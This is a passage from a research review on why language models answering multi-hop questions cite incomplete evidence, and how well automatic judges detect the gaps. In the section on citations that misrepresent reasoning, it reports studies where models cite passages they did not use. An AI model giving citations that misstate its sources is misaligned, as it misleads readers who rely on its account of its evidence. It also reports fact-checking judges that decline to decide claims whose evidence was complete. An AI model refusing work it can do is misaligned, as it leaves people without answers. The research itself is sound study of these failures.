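No published study seems to have compared the citations that the same systems give when they answer the same multi-hop questions from text and from an equivalent graph. KaLMA's scores can't be compared with ALCE's, because the questions, evidence and scoring formulas all differ. This gap is not surprising, since 96% of the studies surveyed by Schreieder and colleagues cite text, and Silvello finds that evaluations largely ignore citations of data.

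In the closest experiment, *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of conflicting claims, each with its own evidence, and had a language model convert some of the evidence from text into triples, tables or infoboxes (the summary boxes on Wikipedia pages). In a hand-checked sample, 98.7% of the conversions preserved the facts. The researchers then gave ten models two conflicting pieces of evidence in different formats. The models mentioned both claims only 3% to 24% of the time. When they chose one, they tended to prefer text and triples to tables and infoboxes. They mentioned both claims much more often when all the evidence was plain text.

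This shows that format affects which evidence a model uses, even when the facts are the same. It could matter for systems that combine sources, like those tested in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), which supplies passages and triples that sometimes disagree. But Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the models cited complete evidence, and their task was to choose between claims rather than combine facts.

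The size of the graph advantage is therefore unknown. 2WikiMultiHopQA would be a reasonable dataset for measuring it, because each question comes with both paragraphs and a path of triples. A fair test would also have to count errors in translating questions into queries, which a comparison of finished citations would leave out.

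## Why do models answer correctly but cite only part of the evidence?

A language model that answers from text has to choose its own citations, without a query that lists what they must include. Models often leave out some of the evidence even when their answer is right. An overall score makes it easy to confuse these citation failures with response failures (wrong answers), because a model that misunderstands a question will usually cite the wrong documents too.

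### Testing citation separately

Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark called CiteControl to study citation failures on their own. They tested 18 language models, from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, on questions that each came with twenty numbered documents. The models had to reply with a short answer and the numbers of the documents a reader would need to verify it, such as "1960 [5] [9]", without explanation. The researchers knew which documents were needed, and they used different datasets to vary how the answer related to those documents.

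| Dataset | Evidence | Is the answer visible in it? |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | One paragraph | Yes, word for word |
| BoolQ-M | One paragraph about an invented entity | No, because the answer is "yes" or "no" |
| MuSiQue | A chain of two to four paragraphs | In the last paragraph only |
| NeoQA, chain questions | Two invented news articles | Mostly in the second article |
| NeoQA, intersection questions | Two invented news articles | Rarely in either |

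For a question with *n* gold documents, the researchers calculated recall as the share of those documents that appeared among the first *n* + 1 citations in the response. A model could therefore cite one wrong document without lowering its recall.

The recall scores cover only questions that the model answered correctly, which keeps response failures out of the score. For MuSiQue and RepliQA, an answer counted as correct if its F1 was above 0.7, so a few partly wrong answers may have been included. Each model's recall also comes from a different set of questions, so Llama-3.1-8B's score of 54.3% on MuSiQue, compared with 49.1% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, doesn't show that the smaller model is better at citing.

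Even on correctly answered questions, citations were more complete where overall answer accuracy was higher, with a correlation of 0.745 across models and tasks. Whatever makes a set of questions hard to answer also seems to make the evidence hard to cite.

### How much evidence is missing?

The best models cited almost perfectly when one paragraph held the answer, and much less well on MuSiQue.

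| Recall on correctly answered questions | RepliQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 49.1% |

Average recall doesn't show how often an answer cites all of its evidence, which matters more to a reader. An average of 50% could mean that every answer cites half of its supporting documents, or that half the answers cite all of them and the rest cite none.

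A MuSiQue question has at most four gold documents, so missing any of them lowers that question's recall by at least 25 points. GPT-5.2 lost 13 points on average. It therefore cited incomplete evidence for between 13% and 52% of its correct answers, and for 26% if the incomplete sets lacked half their documents on average. Llama-3.3-70B cited incomplete evidence for at least 51% of its correct answers. GPT-5.2 gave 504 correct answers with incomplete evidence on MuSiQue and none on RepliQA.

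A similar gap appears when the model doesn't have to answer the question. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) gave models a question, its answer and some text, and asked which sentences supported the answer. Precision and recall again compare the chosen sentences with the gold ones. On SQuAD, where each question is about one Wikipedia paragraph, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had 95.3% precision and 95.6% recall. On HotpotQA, its precision was still 87.6%, but its recall was only 37.5%. Some of HotpotQA's gold sentences are unnecessary, so the model probably missed less of the needed evidence than this suggests, but those sentences are unlikely to explain the whole 58-point difference in recall.

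### Stopping too early

On MuSiQue, recall was highest for the document that contains the answer and much lower for documents earlier in the chain. In the Kinshasa example, a model with this pattern would cite the report of the coup but omit the page about the capital.

Incomplete responses usually cited one or two correct documents and left out the rest. When GPT-5.2 failed to cite the full set on MuSiQue, it gave one citation too few on average, and 89% of those it gave were correct. Llama-3.3-70B gave 1.3 too few, and 85% were correct. Nearly all responses from both models had at least one citation. Wrong citations were a larger part of the problem on NeoQA, where Qwen3-32B's incomplete responses were only 0.4 citations short on average, but a third of their citations were wrong.

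Telling models to cite more may not help much, because for most of them each further citation was less likely to be correct than the one before. Models that came closer to the right number of citations also tended to be less precise. Phi-4, for example, was only 0.5 citations short on MuSiQue, and 73% of its citations were correct. The GPT models were an exception and stayed precise to the last citation, so they might gain more from being told to cite more.

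Training helps more than size does. Radevski and colleagues had a large model write questions that could be answered only by combining linked sentences from Wikipedia, which gave them about a million training examples with known evidence. A Llama model with one billion parameters, trained on these examples, reached 89.6% precision and 69.4% recall on HotpotQA, better on both than a model seventy times its size without this training. It still missed almost a third of the evidence sentences, and it may partly have learned where such sentences tend to be, because HotpotQA also pairs linked Wikipedia articles.

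### The pull of the visible answer

One possible reason models cite only the last document in a chain is that they search for documents containing the words of their answer. In MuSiQue, the last document contains on average 97% of the answer's words. Earlier documents contain 7% to 12%, about the same as the distractors (10%). The words of the question are little help either, because the gold documents contain 36% to 46% of them and the distractors 43%. Wording therefore gives a model no good basis for citing an early document instead of a distractor.

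BoolQ-M shows that models can cite a document that doesn't contain the answer, at least when the question's wording makes that document easy to identify. Its evidence almost never contains the answer, which is just "yes" or "no". Yet GPT-5.2 cited the right paragraph for every question it answered correctly, and Qwen3-32B missed it only once. These questions name their subject, and the gold paragraph contains 72% of the question's words on average, against 27% for distractors.

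One intersection question in NeoQA asks how many days passed between two events that different articles report. Neither article gives the number of days, so neither stands out as the one with the answer. In a chain question, one article usually does. Most models had higher recall on intersection questions than on chain questions, even though they cited the article containing a chain's answer well. Buchmann and Gurevych conclude that models favor the last document in a chain because the answer is visible there, and so cite the earlier one less.

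This is probably not because the evidence for intersection questions is easier to find, since two ordinary search methods did better on the chain questions. The two kinds of question may still differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would keep the question and documents the same except for whether the last document states the answer in the same words.

### Did the model remember the missing fact?

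Perhaps the model omits document 2 because it didn't need it. It could recall the well-known fact that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo, read the date in document 4, and cite document 4 as the only one it used. This explanation is plausible in general, because Tao and colleagues found that models usually still answered after the gold evidence for one step was deleted.

To test whether memory affects citation, Buchmann and Gurevych asked some of the models the same questions without any documents. If a model's answer F1 was still above 0.7, they treated the question as contaminated, meaning that its answer was probably in the training data. They treated questions with an F1 below 0.3 as uncontaminated and left out the rest. They expected models to cite less well on contaminated questions. On MuSiQue, models clearly cited better on them, while on RepliQA and BoolQ-M the result varied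 between models.

Already having the answer does not by itself make a model's citations worse. This may be because contaminated questions are about better-known people and places, whose documents are easier to connect.

But this test checks whether a model can answer the whole question from memory, not whether it has memorized the missing fact. A model that has memorized that Kinshasa is the capital but nothing about the coup would fail without documents, so the question would be classed as uncontaminated. Given the documents, the model might use the one about the coup and skip the one about the capital. If there are many such cases, they could explain why recall was lower in the uncontaminated group.

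NeoQA is better evidence against the memory explanation, because its events are invented and no model can answer an early hop from memory. Llama-3.3-70B still had a recall of only 61.4%, and Qwen3-32B had 81.4%. However, NeoQA offers six answer options, and GPT-5.2 picked the right one 46.7% of the time without reading any articles, far above the 17% expected from guessing. So GPT-5.2 may have reached some of its correct answers without using both articles.

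To tell these explanations apart, researchers could delete the early document from each question and see whether the model still answers correctly. If models mainly leave out citations to documents they don't need, the omissions should be concentrated in the questions they still answer correctly. Under either explanation, the model has not followed the instruction to cite every paragraph needed to verify the answer.

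### Citations that misrepresent the reasoning

The memory explanation depends on models citing the documents they use. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite. After the model answered a single-hop question from five documents, they copied a short phrase from its answer into a document it had not cited for that phrase, then asked the question again. In one case they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union Address, and the model cited that passage as evidence that Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.

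When the model repeated the inserted phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was about something unrelated, 57% if the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They planted four words from the answer in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The citation moved to the altered passage 9% to 15% of the time on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and 3% of the time on a set about web pages. The rates may be lower partly because Qwen could give only one citation per sentence and had to drop the original to cite the altered passage, while Command R+ could keep its original citations and add another. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search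 agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Unsurprisingly, none cited more faithfully, since the reward took no account of citations.

They point out another explanation for such results. Once the words are in the passage, a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction, not because it had already chosen its answer. The test is therefore stronger evidence that models tend to cite passages containing the answer's wording than that they invent a justification afterwards. For a chain question, that tendency is enough to make a model favor document 4 over document 2.

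What happens inside the model is less clear. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. They ran the same question twice, with a relevant document and then an irrelevant one, and copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the state at the word "Uganda" was enough to switch the citation on or off. That state apparently encoded that the name also occurred in the document. The state at the answer mattered less than they expected, which suggests that citing is partly separate from answering.

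This result can be reconciled with CiteControl because the experiment used single documents that contained both the name in the question and the answer, so it could not show which match matters more. In a chain, the two matches point to different documents. A model that looks for names from the question should cite document 2, which mentions the DR Congo, rather than document 4, which contains the answer. CiteControl suggests that models usually follow the match with the answer, though nobody has traced this inside a model.

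In a further test on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B cited exactly the required documents for 0.1% of them. Making the internal components that promote citation 20% stronger raised this to 2.4%. Both figures are far too low to be typical of models that cite sources. A response counted only if it cited every required document and no others, and citations written in words, such as "from Document 1", didn't count. The improvement still shows that part of the problem is a general tendency to cite too little.

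A model can also use a document and not cite it. *Read the Route* (2026) studied attention heads, the components of a language model that control how much each word draws on earlier words. It found that a few heads linked each description in a question to the entity it referred to before the model had written anything. Switching off eight of these heads cut accuracy from 40.1% to 19.7% on two-hop MuSiQue questions that describe the bridge entity without naming it. This suggests that at least some models work out the bridge entity from the documents while reading the question. By the time the model writes its answer, it may have already used the bridge entity, and little sign of that use may remain.

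### Attributing answers by attention

If a model's citations don't reflect the evidence it used, its attention may be a better guide. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the parts of a model that copy an answer from a supplied text. They changed facts in the text, for example by moving Seattle's Space Needle to New York, so that the model could give the expected answer only by reading it. In each model they found a few attention heads that concentrated on the answer's words in the text. Their method, AttnAttrib, uses one such head. For each word the model writes, it finds the passage the head attends to most, and returns the highest-scoring passages as citations. This takes almost no extra computation.

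The method worked well for questions with one supporting passage, but on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, its F1 against the gold evidence fell as the number of hops grew.

| F1 by number of hops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Only the early part of this decline is reliable, because few of the questions had more than two hops. Basu and colleagues must also count hops differently from MuSiQue, since every HotpotQA question is built on two paragraphs. But one would expect a decline from a head that looks for the answer's words, because it tends to miss evidence that doesn't contain them, as the citing models do.

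Attention to a passage doesn't prove that the model used it either. When Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in the text with a dash, the model answered from memory, but the attention head still attended strongly to the dash. A citation based on that head would have pointed to the dash instead of to evidence for the answer.

### Combining three kinds of citation

As a remedy, Buchmann and Gurevych proposed Citention, which scores every document using each of three kinds of evidence and then combines the scores.

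- **Generated citations.** The score is the probability that the model assigned to writing the citation, averaged over the symbols in it. A document that the model didn't cite gets zero.
- **Attention.** For one head, the score of document *s* is the total attention that a word of the response *r* gives to all the words of *s*, averaged over the words of *r*. The method then takes a weighted average over heads. One version weights all heads equally, and another uses only 16 or 32 heads that gave high scores to relevant documents in training. A third learns its weights by removing documents at random and measuring how much less likely the original response becomes.
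- **Retrieval.** A search method compares each document with the question and the answer. The researchers used a keyword search and Dragon, a neural search model.

The combined score is *w*₁*M*₁ + *w*₂*M*₂ + … + *b*, where each *M* is the score from one method. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from fitting a linear model to training questions. The combined method then cites the documents with the highest scores.

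| Recall on MuSiQue | Generated | Best attention method | Dragon | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 72.7% | 71.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.1% | 67.7% | 71.9% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 85.4% |

Combining the methods helped even Qwen3-32B, whose own citations were better than those of any other single method, because the methods miss different documents. Attention added most for the document containing the answer. Dragon was best for the earlier documents in the chain, since it also searches with the question, which describes where the chain begins.

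These gains need some qualification because each method could return *n* + 1 documents, one more than the gold set contains. A model writing its own citations can stop after one, while a ranking always returns all *n* + 1. This difference alone explains little of the improvement. If a model has cited one of two gold documents, adding two more at random would find the missing one only 2 times in 19, which raises recall by about five points. But outside a benchmark nobody knows *n*, so a real system would have to decide how many documents to show. The score also ignores precision, so it doesn't penalize the extra citation, even though at least one of the three documents returned for a two-hop question is always unnecessary.

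In a further test on questions about scientific papers and summaries of government reports, an attribution judge scored the two passages the method ranked highest. The combination beat the model's own citations in all but one case, but it was not always better than attention alone, so no single set of weights suits every kind of question. With Llama-3.3-70B, the judge accepted the evidence for 46.7% of answers about scientific papers with the model's own citations, 73.2% with the combination and 75.7% with the selected attention heads.

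Attention is also unavailable for closed models such as GPT-5.2, because outsiders can't see their internal states. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the attention scores were worse unless the researchers excluded that reasoning, perhaps because the models were using it instead of the documents. The reasoning often names the bridge entity that the short answer leaves out, which is one reason to break an answer into its steps before adding citations.

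## Can people and automatic judges tell when the evidence is complete?

An incomplete set of citations does little harm if somebody notices the gap. A checker who sees only document 4 for the Kinshasa answer should reject that evidence as incomplete. Human annotators can make such checks, but Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) put the cost at about a dollar per example in *AttributionBench*. Large evaluations therefore tend to use automatic attribution judges, and the reliability of their scores depends on how well the judge spots missing evidence.

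### Making incomplete evidence from a graph

Testing a judge requires many examples in which the tester knows exactly what is missing. Hu and colleagues generated 161,174 of them for the CAQA benchmark. They started with questions from two knowledge-graph datasets, GrailQA and WebQSP, and used the Freebase triples that match each question's query as evidence. They also added conditions to many queries so that more answers would depend on several facts.

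One of their chains links the politician Rick Scott to his birthplace, Bloomington, and then links Bloomington to McLean County, where it is the county seat. They edited the triples to produce evidence of known quality.

| Label | Edit to the triples | What the evidence for this chain would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | None | Scott's birthplace and its county |
| Partially supportive | Delete one triple | Only one of those facts |
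| Contradictory | Replace the answer with another entity of the same type | A different county |
| Irrelevant | Take unrelated triples about the same starting entity | Something else about Scott |

ChatGPT then wrote the triples out as sentences, which served as the citations. Two annotators checked 100 of these texts. One judged that 92 stated every triple correctly, and the other judged that 95 did.

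CAQA also has intersection questions, such as which group fought in the Battle of Vicksburg and was based in Montgomery. The researchers made partial evidence for these by removing the facts that connect one of the two conditions to the answer. Many WebQSP answers are wrong or out of date, but this matters less than usual because the label depends on whether the text supports the answer, not whether the answer is true.

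CAQA's cases are easier than real citations in some ways. Most of the evidence is about 25 tokens long, and the cases leave out reasoning about dates and numbers. Hu and colleagues give the example of an answer that says England last reached the World Cup quarter-finals in 1990 but cites a page saying the team finished fourth in 2018. To see the mistake, a judge has to know that a team can't finish fourth without playing a quarter-final.

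### GPT-4's trouble with chains

Hu and colleagues tested 25 judges, all built on models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the share of cases a judge labeled correctly, and guessing would give about 0.25.

| Judge | Preparation | One fact | Chain | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 0.685 | 0.451 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4 | Four examples | 0.745 | 0.492 | 0.473 |
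| GPT-4o | None | 0.676 | 0.591 | 0.470 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.545 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 0.566 | 0.579 | 0.566 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned on CAQA | 0.956 | 0.852 | 0.937 |

GPT-4 did much worse when the answer depended on several facts. Showing it one example of each label helped with single facts and chains but made it slightly worse on intersections.

Several open models did not have this problem. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B scored about the same on chains as on single facts, and they beat GPT-4 on chains. The comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair, because the GPT models judged only 3,000 of the 23,963 test cases and received a longer prompt that defined each label.

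The mix of labels may also matter. The researchers did not delete anything from single-triple queries, since that would leave no evidence. If those queries therefore include no partially supported cases, all 5,065 such cases in the test set are among the other 13,520. Partial support is the hardest label to recognize, so this could account for some of GPT-4's drop. But it does not explain the open models' results well. Llama-3.1-70B was far worse than GPT-4 at recognizing partial support, so such a mix should have lowered its performance more than GPT-4's, but it did not.

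The fine-tuned judges give firmer evidence that chains are harder. All were given the same test with the same prompt, after training on more than 46,000 chains. Mistral-7B still mislabeled 15% of chains, compared with 4% of one-fact cases and 6% of intersections. The other four fine-tuned judges in the main results also mislabeled chains more often than either of the other types.

### Accepting part of the evidence as all of it

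Among models without fine-tuning, GPT-4 was the best at recognizing partial support, with an F1 of 0.520 when given examples. Without examples, it scored 0.456, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.168. When judges erred, they usually labeled partial support as full support, even when part of the information was plainly missing.

For 200 partially supported answers, the researchers had a language model write each of the original triples as a short statement. People judged that the citations supported 58% of these facts, while GPT-4 accepted 84% and GPT-3.5 accepted 93%. Three judges fine-tuned on CAQA accepted only 18% or 19%. Learning to label whole answers evidently did not teach them to recognize whether a text supports a single fact.

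The training also did not carry over well to real answers. Hu and colleagues labeled 215 outputs from ALCE by hand with the same four labels. Vicuna-13B, which scored 0.933 on CAQA after fine-tuning, scored 0.38 on these outputs, with an F1 of 0.24 for partial support. A little extra training on the new material raised these scores to 0.52 and 0.36. A judge that does well on sentences generated from triples may mostly have learned to recognize when triples have been deleted.

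Many of the false acceptances occur because the answer and the evidence share words. In one pattern, the answer names the soundtrack of a video game, but the evidence is only about a designer's work on that game. Judges often accepted this evidence as support because the game's title and the words "video game" appear in both.

Document 4 in the Kinshasa example would be even more likely to mislead a judge, since it shares the coup, the date and the whole answer with the statement. Models that write citations tend to cite it for the same reason. If the judge has the same weakness as the system it is checking, it will miss the system's most common omission, and the system will appear to cite more completely than it does.

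How easily a judge can spot incomplete evidence depends on which triple is missing. Deleting the last triple in a chain may remove the answer itself from the evidence, which a judge can notice by searching for it. If an earlier triple is deleted, the answer is still there, so that search won't reveal the gap. CAQA deletes a triple at random and its main scores combine both cases, so they probably understate how often judges fail to notice that an earlier triple is missing.

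### Real answers and harder questions

AttributionBench has fewer examples than CAQA, but they come from existing studies of citing systems. Li, Yue and colleagues combined seven datasets, reduced the labels to "attributable" and "not attributable", and balanced the two. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had an average F1 of about 78 out of 100 on the four datasets it was trained on and 82 on the other three. GPT-4, which wrote out its reasoning but was not fine-tuned, scored 73 and 79 respectively.

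The judges did worst on ExpertQA, a set of questions that specialists wrote about their own fields. GPT-4 scored 59 and no judge scored above 62, which is not far above guessing. Hu and colleagues report that Chaitanya Malaviya and colleagues, who created ExpertQA, found that the most common automatic judge of the time, AutoIS, often made mistakes when a claim needed several pieces of evidence. This probably explains part of the low scores, but ExpertQA claims are also technical and their evidence is often long.

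Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors as a judge and attributed 66% to missed details or faulty inferences. In one example, the claim was that a man had been an important member of a party but became a traitor. According to the evidence, he seemed to have been a party leader who fell out of favor with the regime. GPT-3.5 treated the two descriptions as equivalent.

Telling the judge to be stricter and to check every detail mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, because the judge accepted fewer unsupported claims but rejected more supported ones. The same would probably happen with multi-hop answers. A judge that requires more explicit evidence will catch more missing premises, but it may also reject two documents that together support the answer.

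AttributionBench can't show how large the problem is for claims that need several sources together, because its main scores don't separate them from claims that need only one. It does join all the evidence for a claim into one text, which is the right input. But one of its seven datasets comes from a 2023 study by Xiang Yue and colleagues, and *CiteEval* (2025) notes that that study's test sets assume each citation is independent of the others, which makes them unsuitable for measuring joint support.

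### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Newer judges have rarely been tested on claims that need several sources. The most direct test, in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, uses video and audio instead of text. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments on whether all the segments cited for a fact together fully support it, and which of them are necessary. They compared nine combinations of model and prompt with these judgments on 80 answers. Gemini 3 Pro did best, at 73.1 out of 100, but the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.9 with a much simpler prompt. Some of the errors may come from misreading a chart or mishearing a speaker, so judging text could be easier.

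For text, the best recent evidence comes from fact-checking, where a judge reads a packet of passages and decides whether they support a claim, refute it or leave it open. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, all open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, on the same packets for 293 claims. The reference answer was "supported" or "refuted" for 215 of the claims, but each judge left between 17 and 82 of these open in its final verdicts, with the smallest model leaving the fewest.

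Some of these packets may really have been incomplete, since the researchers had not checked them. They did trace the evidence in their main experiment, which used the 9-billion-parameter model. There, 34 claims with a definite reference answer ended as "not enough information", and for 33 of these the packet contained all the reference evidence. The judge itself declined to decide in 15 of the 33 cases. In four of them it apparently would not take a further step such as dividing one number by another to check a percentage. (The researchers used Claude, an AI model, to sort the cases by cause, and regard this sorting as exploratory.)

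The fact-checking judges were too strict, whereas those tested on CAQA were too lenient. One reason may be that the fact-checking judges were explicitly allowed to leave a claim undecided. They also read passages that contained all the evidence, which made excessive strictness easier to detect, while CAQA's partial cases lacked some of the evidence, which made excessive leniency easier to detect.

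*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, did test missing evidence. The researchers first gave judges the reference evidence for 300 claims, mixed with unrelated passages. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156 because it declined to decide far more often. The researchers then removed the reference evidence, leaving only the unrelated passages. The judges and a more elaborate procedure that divides the work among several roles still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of claims.

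Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because a model can remember a well-known claim from its training, but they are still errors when the task is to check citations. Removing all the relevant evidence also makes the test easier than removing only part of it. A judge that reaches a verdict from unrelated passages will presumably do so more often when one of two necessary passages remains.

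A single verdict is also somewhat unstable. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the same 293 requests in their main experiment, 20 verdicts changed. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) accordingly treats any one judge's verdict as uncertain and uses reference labels to limit the error in the final score.

These tests don't include the strongest text models of late 2026, which may be much better at detecting a missing premise. Repeating CAQA's deletions with longer passages and current models would show whether they are.

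### Judging one passage at a time

A good judge doesn't help if the procedure around it considers each passage separately. The clearest examples are two claims from the main experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, each supported by two passages together. In both cases, the judge correctly marked each passage as partial support and correctly concluded that the claim was supported.

A program then checked the judge's reply. It allowed the verdict "supported" only if the judge had marked at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. Partial support did not count, so the program changed both verdicts to "not enough information". It is sensible to stop the judge from asserting something it can't trace to a passage, but under this rule no case of joint support can pass unless the judge overrates one of the passages.

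Two claims are too few to estimate how often this happens, and their sources, FEVER and AVeriTeC, were not designed to test joint support. But other evaluations rely on the same assumption. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests eight judges on 624 pairs, each with one claim and one source. In one pair, the claim calls a Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. A judge needs only that source to decide. A judge given the Kinshasa answer and document 4 as a pair could only mark the citation as insufficient, whatever else the system had cited.

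Human labels can also miss support that comes only from combining paragraphs. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset of 1,002 model-written answers divided into 3,360 reasoning steps. For each step that stated a fact, annotators read one Wikipedia paragraph at a time and chose between full support, partial support, contradiction and no support. They stopped at the first paragraph that fully supported or contradicted the step, or after three paragraphs. They had no way to record that two paragraphs supported a step only when read together.

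This problem affects single steps less than whole answers, because a step often states just one fact. Even so, when Jacovi and colleagues reexamined 40 steps that the annotators had found unsupported, 21 were true. For 13 of those 21, the paragraph was relevant, but confirming the step took further reasoning or background knowledge, such as which football clubs play in Spain's La Liga. A second paragraph could have supplied some of that knowledge.

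REVEAL also has labels for whether a step follows logically from the steps before it, which often means combining several statements. T5-XXL-TRUE, the entailment model behind both AutoIS and the ALCE tests, had an F1 of 88.4 when it compared a step with one paragraph, the highest of the six judges. It scored only 47.3 when it judged whether a step followed from earlier ones, the lowest of the five judges that attempted this. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 44. The two tasks differ in other ways, but this is a poor result for a model that many evaluations rely on to recognize joint support.

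It is better to give the judge all the cited passages together, as Zhao and colleagues do when evaluating their search system. Their judge receives the question, the answer and the cited parts of each page, and is instructed to use no outside knowledge and not to count missing context as support. It first rates the whole set as giving full, partial or no support. Then it picks one minimal group of pages that preserves everything the set supports, keeping pages that complement each other and only one of any duplicates. These instructions suit answers that need several passages together for support, but the CAQA results are a reason to test how reliably a model follows them.

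### How often people agree

Researchers usually evaluate an automatic judge by comparing it with people, which works best when people agree with each other. In REVEAL, five annotators labeled each step. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.49 for whether a paragraph supported a step and 0.46 for whether a step followed logically from earlier ones. Both are low for a reference standard, especially since the annotators had gone through three pilot rounds.

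In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that won three of the five votes. Jacovi and colleagues set these answers aside and looked for the causes of disagreement. For steps that stated facts, the two most common were how much background knowledge a checker may bring to the evidence (26%) and what the rating categories meant (24%). Only 1.5% of the disputed steps involved combining claims within the evidence, but annotators who read one paragraph at a time seldom have to do that.

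No published study seems to report agreement separately for claims that need one source and claims that need several. The nearest figure is from HotpotQA, where a second worker gave the same answer and chose exactly the same supporting sentences for about half of the questions. This figure measures whether people select the same evidence, which is harder than agreeing on whether a given set of evidence is complete.

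Annotators and judges may also see different evidence. In AttributionBench, annotators had often seen the entire web page, while the judge received only an extract. Li and colleagues blamed this difference for 26.8% of the errors they examined. An annotator who has read the whole page can easily accept an extract that lacks a necessary fact, because they already know it.

It isn't always clear who is right in these cases. One claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The extract said that by 2026 Ireland would not have played in the finals since a campaign 24 years earlier, which would be 2002. The annotators accepted the claim and the judge rejected it. Li and colleagues thought that nobody could reach the annotators' conclusion from the extract, but the dates make the annotators' label easy to defend. A strict reader could still reject the claim because the extract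 doesn't name the World Cup.

### The premises that people leave out

People also leave out evidence when they write their own citations. For example, Ansari and Liza used a solver to check 386 human-written solutions to logic problems from the P-FOLIO collection, and 202 (52%) passed every check.

Most individual steps were sound, and 82% of those that the solver could test followed from the premises they cited. But the solutions averaged about four steps, and one failed step was enough to reject a solution.

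In 191 of the 230 failed steps, the conclusion followed from the full set of premises, but the writer had cited too few premises or the wrong one. Ansari and Liza checked the other 39 by hand and found 21 human reasoning errors, 11 translation errors and 7 errors in the dataset's own formulas. In one of the reasoning errors, the writer took the premise that a Harry Styles song is not both from the 12th century and classical music that a man named Max listens to, and concluded that it was neither.

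By this count, faulty reasoning affected about 2% of the tested steps and faulty citation about 15%. The citation figure is approximate because translation mistakes could have caused some of those failures. In a sample of 50 steps that passed, four had translations that did not match the original sentence. Ansari and Liza also warn that the 52% pass rate does not measure how well people reason, since a solution can fail for reasons unrelated to its writer. For example, the released data had lost some earlier steps that later ones refer to.

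These writers could see the whole problem, so they could use a premise without noticing that they hadn't cited it. Annotators who have read every document are in a similar position. If their selections become a benchmark's gold evidence, systems can score higher for citing incomplete evidence. In the step about Heinrich Schmidt, the writer cited the premise that he was a member of two parliaments but not the premise that he was a German politician. A system that copied this citation would get perfect precision and recall, while one that cited both premises, which the reader needs, would get only 50% precision.

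P-FOLIO shows how people cite, but they may be more careful when checking someone else's citations. Benchmark builders could therefore give the selected evidence to a second person who has not seen the other documents and ask whether it is enough. That person can still fill a gap from general knowledge, for example by knowing the capital of the DR Congo, so the check works best with obscure or invented facts. For material that translates well into logic, Ansari and Liza suggest using their solver to decide which human-written references need review. In P-FOLIO, a reviewer would recheck 230 steps, most of which would need only a corrected citation.

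## Does citing each reasoning step solve the problem?

The human-written P-FOLIO solutions at least show their steps. Most systems give an answer and a few document numbers, so the reader has to work out which fact each document is meant to supply. A natural remedy is to split the answer into steps small enough that one document can support each, and to cite that document at the step.

### The Kinshasa answer in three sentences

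With the steps written out, the answer looks like this:

1. Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo (document 2).
2. A coup took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004 (document 4).
3. So a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo on 28 March 2004.

A checker needs only one document to verify each of the first two sentences, which is the kind of comparison automatic judges do best. The text now names the bridge entity, so a gap is easy to see. If a system cites only document 4, sentence 1 either has no source or is missing, and in both cases the reader knows what to look for.

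Sentence 3, the only one that answers the question, still has no source of its own. It follows from the other two, so somebody has to check the inference as well as the two citations. The inference is simple here, partly because the writer has already assumed that both documents mean the same Kinshasa. In the same format, the false conclusion about a tornado in the capital of Illinois would seem to follow from two well-sourced sentences about Springfield, and checking each citation separately would not reveal the mistake.

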